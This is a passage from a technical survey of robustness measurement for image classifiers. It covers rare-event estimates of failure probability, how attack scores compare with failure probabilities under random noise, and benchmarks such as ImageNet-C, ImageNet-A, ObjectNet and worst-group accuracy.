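Between stages, the method moves the points by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Each point moves like a ball on a landscape that slopes down toward errors. It gets a random push and rolls for several small steps, and the method then accepts or rejects the move to correct for inaccuracies in those steps. A simpler variant, Langevin Monte Carlo, takes a single step per push and did about as well.

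Tit and colleagues first tested gradient methods on a linear problem with a known answer. At a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, using the gradient helped little, and its advantage disappeared as the computing budget grew. At $10^{-12}$, the gradient methods were clearly more accurate for the same number of network runs.

For an MNIST image at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.15, the reference value for the failure probability was $2.7\times10^{-16}$. The new method reached it with 10 rounds of moves per stage, while splitting needed 500 or more and gave more scattered results. The saving in computation is less than fiftyfold, because each gradient counts as two runs of the network and a single move may need several gradients. The probability can also depend steeply on the budget. For the same image at 0.18, the reference value was $1.7\times10^{-7}$, more than 600 million times higher.

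Splitting did worse on ImageNet. On one image, tested with a ResNet-18, the reference failure probability was $1.1\times10^{-8}$ and splitting returned zero. On another, tested with a MobileNetV2, the reference was $3.2\times10^{-11}$ and splitting gave estimates that were far too low. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a zero as reassurance, but the ImageNet evidence covers only two images. On MNIST, the reference value came from a long run of the new method, and the splitting runs with the most moves on that image had only 8 or 16 points, compared with the 10,000 that Webb and colleagues used. A plain sample of a billion draws would have contained about eleven failures of the ResNet-18, enough for an independent check.

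The method also needs a gradient, so it cannot be used on models without one, such as random forests. If a defence flattens the gradient, as many of the defences broken in 2018 did, it no longer shows which way to step, and the method loses its advantage over random steps.

### Importance sampling and the nearest failures

Importance sampling takes a more direct route to rare failures. It draws perturbations from a different distribution, $\tilde\mu$, under which errors are common, and corrects for the change by weighting each error:

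$$p=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\tilde\mu}\Big[\mathbf 1\{s(x+\delta)\ge 0\}\,\frac{\mu(\delta)}{\tilde\mu(\delta)}\Big].$$

Suppose a classifier fails when a standard normal variable exceeds 5.42, which has a probability of 3 in 100 million. If the engineer instead samples from a normal distribution with the same variance centred at 5.42, half the draws are failures, each with a weight of at most $4\times10^{-7}$. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% then takes about 620 draws instead of 3.3 billion.

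The new centre is the most probable failure in its part of the space, which Bai and colleagues call a dominating point. With Gaussian noise of equal strength on every pixel, the most probable failure overall is the one closest to the original image. If failures also occur in other directions, the standard method uses a mixture of distributions, one centred on each dominating point.

Leaving out a failure region can produce an error that the sample doesn't reveal. Suppose the classifier in the example also fails below −5.42, so that the true probability is 6 in 100 million. A sampler centred on 5.42 has a chance of about $10^{-27}$ per draw of hitting the second region. In practice it never does, so the estimate is stable at about 3 in 100 million, half the true value, with a small standard error. A draw that did land there would have a weight of around $10^{19}$ and would ruin the estimate.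 This possibility makes the estimator unbiased in theory, but it also makes the variance enormous.

Webb and colleagues ruled out importance sampling, arguing that it scales poorly to many dimensions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, tested it on an MNIST image with 784 pixel values. The network had two layers of 20 neurons and about 95% accuracy. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2 to every pixel and looked for the dominating points with mixed integer programming, an exact search related to the methods formal verifiers use. They stopped the search after a week, having found 100 points, although many more probably remained.

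The sampling itself needed relatively few draws. With 100,000 draws, mixtures of 1 to 41 dominating points gave almost the same estimates, and these matched the estimates from 10 million plain draws wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. Adding more points tended to widen the confidence intervals. Bai and colleagues also proved that, under standard conditions, the most probable dominating point alone is sufficient as failures become rarer, provided that the sample isn't too large. This is because the other regions' share of the failure probability approaches zero.

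In the one-dimensional example, the two failure regions are equally probable, so the theorem requires a mixture that covers both. A user who has found only one of them cannot tell that this condition is violated. Bai and colleagues therefore warn of underestimation and recommend their approach as a complement to the standard recipe, for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible. It is infeasible for any modern image classifier, since a week was not enough for a network with 40 hidden neurons.

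### Why estimates tend to be too low

Splitting can miss a failure region in much the same way. Suppose all the errors around an image lie in one small region, where a random draw lands with a probability of 1 in a million. In a separate, broad area, the classifier comes close to an error without making one. If the moves are too short to cross from the broad area to the small region, the run can find the errors only if one of its first 10,000 draws lands among them, which has a 1% chance of happening. In the other 99% of runs, the points gather in the broad area, the levels approach zero without reaching it, and the algorithm returns a failure probability of zero.

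The one successful run in a hundred returns about 1 in 10,000, because one of its 10,000 starting points was already a failure. The average over all runs is 1 in a million, which is correct, but a single run is almost certain to be too low. Repeating the run is a weak check, because thirty independent runs would all return zero 74% of the time and show no spread. Plain sampling does better here. Ten million draws, which require as many network evaluations as a single round of moves, would contain about ten failures.

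Tit and colleagues describe underestimation as a well-known tendency of rare-event methods and explain it by the same imbalance between many low results and a few very high ones. This is the harmful direction of error for a safety score, because it makes the classifier look more reliable than it is. Running the method again with twice as many moves is a useful check. If the estimate rises, the earlier number of moves was too small. A stable estimate is weaker evidence that the number was large enough, since twice as many moves may still not cross the gap in the example.

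A correct estimate of zero does not prove that no error exists. In the MNIST training experiment, Webb and colleagues set the threshold $P_{\min}$ at $e^{-250}$, or about $3\times10^{-109}$. A region with a probability that small can still be wide, because an MNIST image has 784 pixel values. A box that covers 73% of the allowed range of every pixel has a probability of about $0.73^{784}$, which is close to the threshold. An attack could therefore have ample room to succeed even when the algorithm's estimate is zero. A positive estimate is as conclusive as a successful attack, because the algorithm has found actual inputs that cause errors.

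Nobody has compared these estimators systematically. Zhao lists 15 papers since 2019 that estimate failure probabilities or related scores, and notes that no benchmark existed for them. Until sampling methods have a regular comparison like the verifiers' annual competition, an engineer who gets an estimate of zero from splitting should also draw a plain random sample and report both results. If the plain sample contains no failures, it gives a bound of $3/n$, which is much weaker than the splitting run's threshold but doesn't depend on how well the run moved its points.

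## Where attack scores and failure probabilities disagree

An attack can make a classifier fail on every test image, even when the classifier still gets more than 97% of randomly perturbed images right. The attack looks for one error near each image, while random sampling measures the share of the surrounding space that errors fill. In thousands of dimensions, a region of errors can lie very close to an image and still fill almost none of the space around it.

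### A linear classifier in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose a two-class classifier has a flat boundary between its classes, and an image lies at a Euclidean distance $m$ from it. An attacker who can move the image by a distance $r$ moves it straight toward the boundary and succeeds whenever $r$ is greater than $m$.

Random noise of the same length $r$ points in an arbitrary direction, and only its component towards the boundary can cause an error. The noise spreads its squared length $r^2$ over $d$ perpendicular directions, which leaves an average of $r^2/d$ for each, so the component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of $r/\sqrt d$. In many dimensions this component is close to normally distributed, and therefore

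$$\Pr[\text{error}]\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m\sqrt d}{r}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072 and its square root is about 55.4.

| Distance to the boundary | Attack of length $r$ | Probability that noise of length $r$ causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| $r/5$ | succeeds | $7\times10^{-29}$ |
| $r/10$ | succeeds | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| $r/20$ | succeeds | 0.3% |
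| $r/50$ | succeeds | 13% |

At a distance of $r/10$, the attacker can move the image ten times as far as necessary, but random noise causes an error only about 1.5 times in 100 million. This probability falls as the number of input values grows. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values, it is below $10^{-300}$ at the same ratio of distance to $r$.

The cause is easiest to see with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Suppose all 3,072 values have equal influence on the classifier's answer. An attack shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, and the effects add up to 3,072$\epsilon$. Uniform noise shifts about half the values in the opposite direction, so most of the effects cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 32$\epsilon$, which is 1/96 of the attack's total effect.

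### Errors in noise as evidence of errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in reverse. If a linear classifier has an error rate $\mu$ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance from the original image to the nearest error must be

$$m=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

This formula also gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing, where $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies not assigned the winning class. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. A seemingly good result in heavy noise therefore implies an adversarial example very close to the image.

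Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, they found the noise level at which the error rate reached 1%, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the formula's prediction. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest known errors were further away than predicted.

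The formula can still be far off for a single image. An ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the poodle class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

A theorem gives a bound without assuming linearity. If the error rate in the noise, $\mu$, is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. For half of the copies to be at least 0.5 from any error at $\sigma=0.1$, the error rate in that noise must be below 3 in 10 million. The theorem applies to the noisy copies and does not limit how close an error can be to the original image.

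Ford and colleagues also suggested using noise to check defences. They tested several defences that had seemed strong only because they blocked gradients, and found that none improved performance in Gaussian noise. The noise test doesn't use gradients, so blocking them can't inflate the result. Failing the test is a reason to suspect a defence but doesn't prove it ineffective, because adversarial training made one MNIST network more robust to small perturbations without improving its performance in noise.

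### Attack scores and failure probabilities for 229 networks

Attack scores and failure probabilities differ in size, and they can also rank classifiers differently. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 229 networks, which they trained with 13 methods on seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved both robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness. Training on random noise improved probabilistic robustness but left accuracy under strong attacks near zero.

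The table shows four of their ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. Probabilistic robustness leaves out images that the network misclassifies before they are altered, whereas accuracy under AutoAttack counts them as failures. The last three columns show probabilistic robustness multiplied by accuracy on unaltered images, so that these images count as failures there too.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.08 | All images, 0.12 |
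|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55% | 44.77% | 99.63% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

(KL-PGD looks for perturbations that change the network's predicted probabilities as much as possible, instead of those that raise the cross-entropy loss.)

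Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. By their measure, the adversarially trained networks do better at every radius. When all test images are counted, which network does better depends on the radius. At 0.03, the conventional network classifies 92.6% of randomly perturbed images correctly and the PGD-trained network only 83.5%, because PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points. At 0.12, the PGD-trained network is ahead by almost 35 points.

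Noise training also does better by this measure. A network that Zhang and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise and tested on uniform noise classifies 89.8% of all images correctly at 0.08, well above both adversarially trained networks. At 0.12 it matches PGD training, at 79.6%. Someone who expects only mild random noise therefore has a reason to prefer noise training. Training on uniform noise is also faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data instead of 30 for PGD training.

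The choice of attack can change the result of such comparisons. A network trained with the tail-risk method of Robey and colleagues kept 33.45% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but a different gradient attack reduced its accuracy to zero. The PGD result alone would suggest a compromise between the two kinds of robustness.

### Noise biased towards an attack

To tell whether an attack has found an isolated point or part of a large region of errors, Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed a score called directional perturbation risk:

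1. Attack an image and record the direction of the resulting perturbation as a vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Draw Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 for every pixel value, and add $\kappa v$ to it.
3. Rescale the result to the size of the attack's perturbation and apply it to the image.
4. Repeat this 256 times and compute the share of errors.

The noise has no preferred direction when $\kappa=0$ and approaches the attack's perturbation as $\kappa$ grows. Rossolini's reference value for $\kappa$ is the fourth root of the number of input values, about 20 for ImageNet. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

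| Attack | Success rate | Risk at the reference value | $\kappa$ needed for a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100.0% | 1.5% | 244 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 |
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| Rossolini's noise-aware attack | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |

PGD with 20 steps succeeds on almost every image, yet noise that leans moderately in the same direction rarely causes an error. FGSM fails on 7% of the images, but noise leaning in its directions causes errors six times as often as with PGD. Rossolini's own attack averages the gradient over ten noisy copies at each step, which favours directions that work over a wider area. Results were similar for other networks. For a vision transformer, PGD succeeded on 99.7% of the images, but the risk was 0.9%.

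Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits very narrow regions of errors. The low risk alone doesn't establish this. For the linear classifier above, the directional perturbation risk is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\kappa-\frac{m\sqrt d}{r}\right).$$

For an ImageNet image with $\kappa=20$ and a boundary at $r/10$, the expression in brackets is about −19 and the risk is practically zero, even though every point beyond the boundary is an error. The sixfold difference in risk between PGD and FGSM is better evidence. On a linear classifier, both attacks would find the same direction and have the same risk, so the difference suggests that the later steps of PGD adapt the perturbation to small details of the boundary.

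Rossolini describes noise at the reference value as statistically plausible, because adding a vector of length 20 hardly changes a noise vector whose typical length is 388. In the direction of the attack, however, unbiased noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it would practically never produce a shift of 20. The risks of 1.5% and 10.6% therefore do not estimate the failure probability under ordinary random noise, which may be far lower. When Rossolini also tested unbiased noise, far fewer images had at least one error than under attack, even with up to 700,000 draws per image, except at large budgets.

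At $\kappa=5$, the high-risk images were mostly those that the network had classified with low confidence, so an engineer testing reliability could use confidence to decide which images to sample more heavily. At $\kappa=50$ and above, many confidently classified images were also at high risk, so confidence is a poor guide to which images are vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Rossolini recommends that engineers keep using attacks but report the perturbation risk alongside the results.

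### Optimising the noise itself

Engineers rarely know the true distribution of the noise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, proposed to search for the most harmful distribution in a permitted set $\Omega$, all of whose members stay within the perturbation budget:

$$\text{NPPR}(x)=\inf_{\omega\in\Omega}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

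They proved that, averaged over images,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{NPPR}\;\le\;\text{probabilistic robustness}$$

for any fixed distribution in the permitted set. The right-hand inequality holds because a minimum over a set can't exceed the value for one of its members. The left-hand one holds because a classifier that is correct under every perturbation is also correct under every mixture of them. If $\Omega$ contains distributions that always return the same perturbation, the search can pick an adversarial example for each image, and NPPR equals robust accuracy.

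The search uses a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of several normal distributions. A small network sets the weights, means and variances. The method draws noise at low resolution, enlarges it to image size and makes it fit within the budget. Wang and colleagues trained the small network for 50 passes through the data to reduce the correct class's lead in the classifier's scores, then counted the classifier's errors on test images it had originally classified correctly.

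For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, the new score, which uses optimised noise, was 76.29%. Probabilistic robustness under uniform noise was 97.21%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 0%. The optimised noise causes an error in nearly one in four draws, compared with about one in 36 for uniform noise. On TinyImageNet, the same architecture scored 53.20% under optimised noise and 95.17% under uniform noise.

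Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative. It is more pessimistic than estimates based on the usual choices of noise, but it can be too optimistic about the true minimum. Their optimiser considers only Gaussian mixtures, so it may miss a worse distribution of another kind, and it may also fail to find the worst mixture. They acknowledge that restricting the search to mixtures may introduce a gap, and their results for noise with different dependencies show that the gap is large.

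| Noise | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Optimised, may depend on the class | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Optimised, may depend on the image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Optimised, may depend on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| Uniform | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |

Noise that may depend on the image can also ignore it, so allowing this dependence can't raise the true minimum, as Wang and colleagues prove. Yet at 16/255 the estimated minimum rises from 73.25% to 84.17% when the noise may depend on the image, so the 84.17% is at least 10.9 points too high. By the same reasoning, the estimate for noise that may depend on both the image and the class should be no higher than 64.88%, but it is 76.27%. The headline figure of 76.29% also comes from this last setting.

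The estimate also depends on the network that supplies image features to the search. A ResNet-50 classifier scored 86.81% when the search used the classifier's own features, but 80.12% when it used features from a ResNet-18. Its lead over the ResNet-18 classifier shrank from more than 10 points to less than 4 when both searches used ResNet-18 features.

Like accuracy under attack, the new score can only fall with a better search, apart from sampling error. If the set $\Omega$ includes every distribution, the score equals robust accuracy, which is 0% here. The 76% therefore depends on which distributions the mixture can represent and how well the optimiser works, and neither has a clear link to the noise in a real camera. The score would be more useful if engineers limited the set to distributions that their sensors could plausibly produce.

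### Which score for security and which for reliability

Many researchers use attack scores to assess security, where an adversary chooses the input, and failure probabilities to assess reliability, where inputs vary by chance. Each of these uses has critics.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that the usual attack scores have little to do with security. These scores apply to an attacker who is given a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attackers face that restriction. In the common example of a subtly altered stop sign, a vandal could knock the sign over instead. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers don't mind visible changes.

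An attacker can submit unmodified images until the classifier makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training makes this attack easier when it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In PRBench, an attacker would need about 19 random images on average to get an error from the conventional ResNet-18, but only about 6 for the one trained with PGD. Gilmer and colleagues also tested a network that had withstood all known attacks within its $\ell_\infty$ budget by drawing a line at random across handwritten digits. The median number of attempts before an error was six.

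These are strong arguments against treating high robust accuracy as proof of security, but low robust accuracy is harder to dismiss. A classifier that fails on every image when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 also fails when the attacker may change pixels by any amount. This small limit makes the test unrealistically easy for the classifier, so failing it is informative wherever attackers can upload altered image files. Failure is less informative about attackers who can only place objects in front of a camera.

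Researchers also disagree about whether failure probabilities are relevant to security. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that an attack fails, and equates a higher value with greater "intrinsic security". Gilmer and colleagues similarly held that a larger volume of errors in the input space should only make a classifier easier to attack. Goodfellow, a coauthor of their paper, disagreed in a separate subsection. He argued that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat. For each image, for example, FGSM produces a single point, which has no volume but is very often an error.

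The linear classifier example supports Goodfellow's view when the attacker knows the gradient. Such an attacker succeeds on the first attempt, even though the classifier's failure probability is only 1.5 in 100 million. An attacker who only tries random noise needs about 46 million attempts for a 50% chance of success, so a low failure probability does provide security against them. Wang and colleagues mention such unsophisticated attackers as one reason to measure probabilistic robustness. But an attacker can do much better than random noise without gradients. Square Attack keeps the changes that help and often succeeds within a few thousand attempts. The claim of "intrinsic security" therefore holds only against attackers who don't use the results of earlier attempts.

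Goodfellow's alternative was to weigh the two kinds of performance by how often an attacker is likely to be present. If a share $q$ of the inputs comes from attackers, the ResNet-18 trained with PGD is more accurate overall than the conventional one when

$$83.83\,(1-q)+46.34\,q\;>\;94.85\,(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to be above 19%. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 2.3%. The calculation assumes attackers who stay within the budget and succeed as often as AutoAttack does, but it makes the choice between the networks depend on quantities that a company can at least discuss.

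Webb and colleagues argued for measuring how often errors occur, and not just whether one exists. For reliability, their argument is convincing when the noise distribution is realistic. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, show how much this condition matters. They tested a ResNet-18 that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes, with 90.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. To combine these figures into one failure probability, a hospital would need to know how often each kind of change occurs in its own images.

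If a proof shows that an image has no adversarial examples within a given budget, its failure probability is zero under every distribution of perturbations that stays within that budget. Accuracy under attack offers no such guarantee. Most blurs and lighting changes exceed the usual budgets, so a proof within those budgets doesn't cover them. Training against small perturbations can also make a classifier less reliable under natural changes. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55.3% of images correctly when the contrast was severely reduced, compared with 85.7% for a conventional network.

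## Test sets of rare photographs and scores for the worst group

Researchers build test sets of images with fog, motion blur or odd camera angles, either by degrading ordinary photographs or by collecting unusual ones. The score is plain accuracy or error rate, but its meaning depends on how the researchers chose the images.

### ImageNet-C: ordinary photographs with added damage

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 common kinds of simulated image damage, called corruptions, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each is applied at five levels of severity, which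 gives 3.75 million images in total.

Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}(f)$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\text{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

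is the corruption error, usually written as a percentage. The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with values from 57 for brightness to 89 for blur like that of frosted glass.

A classifier can lower its corruption error just by doing better on clean images. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer network misclassifies 23.9% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 75, a quarter lower than AlexNet's 100. But fog adds 36.5 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 36.1 to the newer network's, so they are about equally sensitive to fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared classifiers by these increases and found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

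Hendrycks and Dietterich emphasise that ImageNet-C measures average performance under corruption. It gives frost and JPEG compression equal weight, whatever their frequency in practice. An engineer who wants a worst-case score can report the highest of the 75 error rates instead of the mean. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research teams have prepared the images in slightly different ways, so small differences between published values deserve little attention.

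### ImageNet-A: photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, left the photographs unaltered and searched for hard ones. They used 200 ImageNet classes that are difficult to confuse honestly, leaving out near-identical breeds of dog, for example. For dragonflies, the search went as follows:

1. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photographs from iNaturalist, a website where users post and label pictures of wildlife.
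2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten different crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if a network classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
3. They allowed each kind of confusion at most 15 times, so that no single mistake would dominate. This left 1,452.
4. They picked 80 clear photographs by hand.

ImageNet-A has 7,500 images from 200 ImageNet classes. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from these classes right. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17%, and the best network in the experiments, a vision transformer, got 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, but they tested the graduate students who had helped to build the set. Training a network on 80% of the images did not improve its accuracy on the rest.

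A score of 2% on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that a classifier would fail on 98% of the photographs a user would encounter, because people selected the test images. The 80 dragonflies are only about one in a thousand of the photographs that went into the search. The result of the second step is closer to a failure rate. The filter kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs, so, apart from any wrong labels, the two networks failed on at least that share of what iNaturalist users had uploaded.

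### ObjectNet: controlled backgrounds and viewpoints

Barbu and colleagues created ObjectNet by paying crowdworkers to photograph household objects with specified backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. They did not use a classifier to select the images. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the set contains 50,000 images in 313 classes. ImageNet shares 113 of the classes, which account for 18,574 images. The licence forbids using ObjectNet to tune a model's parameters.

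Leading classifiers of the time were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that this drop conflates the ability to recognize an object with the ability to pick it out of a cluttered scene. ObjectNet pictures often show several objects, and the original test gave the classifier the whole picture instead of the part that contained the target object. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore correctly name something else in the picture. This is a fair criticism of the drop as a measure of sensitivity to viewpoint, but a camera in a kitchen also faces cluttered scenes, so the drop still gives some indication of how classifiers perform in use.

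### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best classifiers now score much higher on all three test sets than earlier ones did. The table gives results from *DINOv3* (2025), which compares several large vision encoders. The researchers froze each encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Encoder | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
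|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 89.0% | 80.2% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 84.6% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 81.7% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 56.5% | 54.5% | 40.0 |

The first and last encoders differ by 4.5 points on ordinary photographs and by 32.5 points on ImageNet-A, so the hard sets show large differences that are barely visible in average accuracy. The best encoder also varies with the hard set. Perception Encoder leads on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, while DINOv3 does best on corrupted images.

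*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 82.8% over four altered versions of the ImageNet test, using a smaller Perception Encoder and 16 training images per class, compared with 61.6% for the best earlier method based on CLIP. But *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that a version of CLIP designed for robustness scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, which was even worse than ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, compared with 2.17% for the conventional one. Neither result supports using accuracy under adversarial attack to predict performance on rare photographs.

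In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) doubt that high ImageNet-C scores show that a model can cope with unfamiliar damage. Modern encoders learn from enormous collections of web images that already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. The team therefore designed six artificial distortions that hardly occur on the web, such as rebuilding the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. In a test with 16 broad classes, one large vision transformer correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted images, 88.2% of images whose brightness alternated in a checkerboard pattern, 45.2% of mosaics and 24.6% of images with stickers.

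These images are hard, but the network can learn to classify many of them. After further training on the same distortions, it reached 80.6% accuracy on mosaics and 67.4% with stickers. Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, where they saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best model far outperformed the best participant on three of the six distortions, including stickers, and the two were close on the others. The participants beat the model most clearly on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

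The criticism limits what ImageNet-C can be used for, but the benchmark is still useful. If a camera produces blurred pictures and the classifier handles blur, it doesn't matter if it learned to do so from blurred training images. But the score gives no assurance about kinds of damage that were missing from the training data. ImageNet-A faces a related doubt, because its photographs came from public websites and some may be in web-scale training sets.

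### When one model selects the test images

Suppose that classifiers A and B each misclassify 100 of 1,000 photographs, and that both misclassify 60 of the same photographs. If a researcher makes a new test set from only the photographs that A got wrong, A scores 0% on it and B scores 40%, even though the two are equally accurate on the original photographs. The scores would be reversed if the researcher kept B's errors instead.

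A weaker classifier can even come out ahead. Let C misclassify 150 of the photographs, of which only 30 are among A's errors. On the test set built from A's errors, C scores 70%, well above B. In general, B's score is

$$1-\Pr[\text{B is wrong}\mid\text{A is wrong}],$$

which depends on how much B resembles A as well as on how good B is.

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) collected images that one version of CLIP had mislabelled. That version scored 1.86% on the resulting set, while AlexNet, a far weaker network, scored 7.34%. Selecting images this way lowers that CLIP version's score in particular, so the comparison doesn't show that AlexNet copes better with hard images.

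ImageNet-A was built from photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so its scores can favour or disfavour networks related to ResNet-50. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that many classifiers with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet score almost zero on ImageNet-A, but that above 80%, ImageNet-A accuracy rapidly catches up with ImageNet accuracy. Part of this steep rise is real progress, and part probably reflects newer networks making different mistakes from ResNet-50. A new search for photographs that one of today's encoders misclassifies would produce a set on which that encoder scores zero.

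There are ways to reduce the distortion. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used a network called EfficientNet to find difficult poses, but EfficientNet had misclassified only half of the images, and the paper compared people and networks separately on the other half. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) goes further. It sorts 40 classifiers by accuracy into 20 neighbouring pairs and tosses a coin to assign one member of each pair to each half. The tests of whether hard images transfer use only classifiers from the evaluation half. This shows whether the images are hard for classifiers that had no influence on the choice, but not how common hard images are.

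### Groups with names: Waterbirds and satellite images

To measure worst-group accuracy, researchers divide a whole test set into groups in advance. The training set of Waterbirds, a dataset by Sagawa and colleagues, has 3,498 images of landbirds on land, 1,057 of waterbirds on water, 184 of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these images right but every image in the last two groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

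Waterbirds is artificial, whereas WILDS is a collection of datasets whose groups arise from real use. One of them, FMoW-WILDS, contains satellite images in 62 classes of building or land use. The training images date from 2003 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) compares four classifiers on FMoW-WILDS. Three are conventional networks pretrained on ImageNet, and the fourth is based on CLIP.

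| Classifier | Accuracy, images up to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, usual training | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, trained for invariance | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The classifiers perform almost the same on the older images. All of them lose accuracy on later images, and each is least accurate on images from Africa.

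Someone still had to think of dividing the images by continent. Li, Namkoong and Xia found modest differences in a DenseNet's results when they divided them by year or region alone, but substantial differences when they combined the two. A test that uses the wrong division can miss a failing group, and there are soon too many possible combinations to check by hand.

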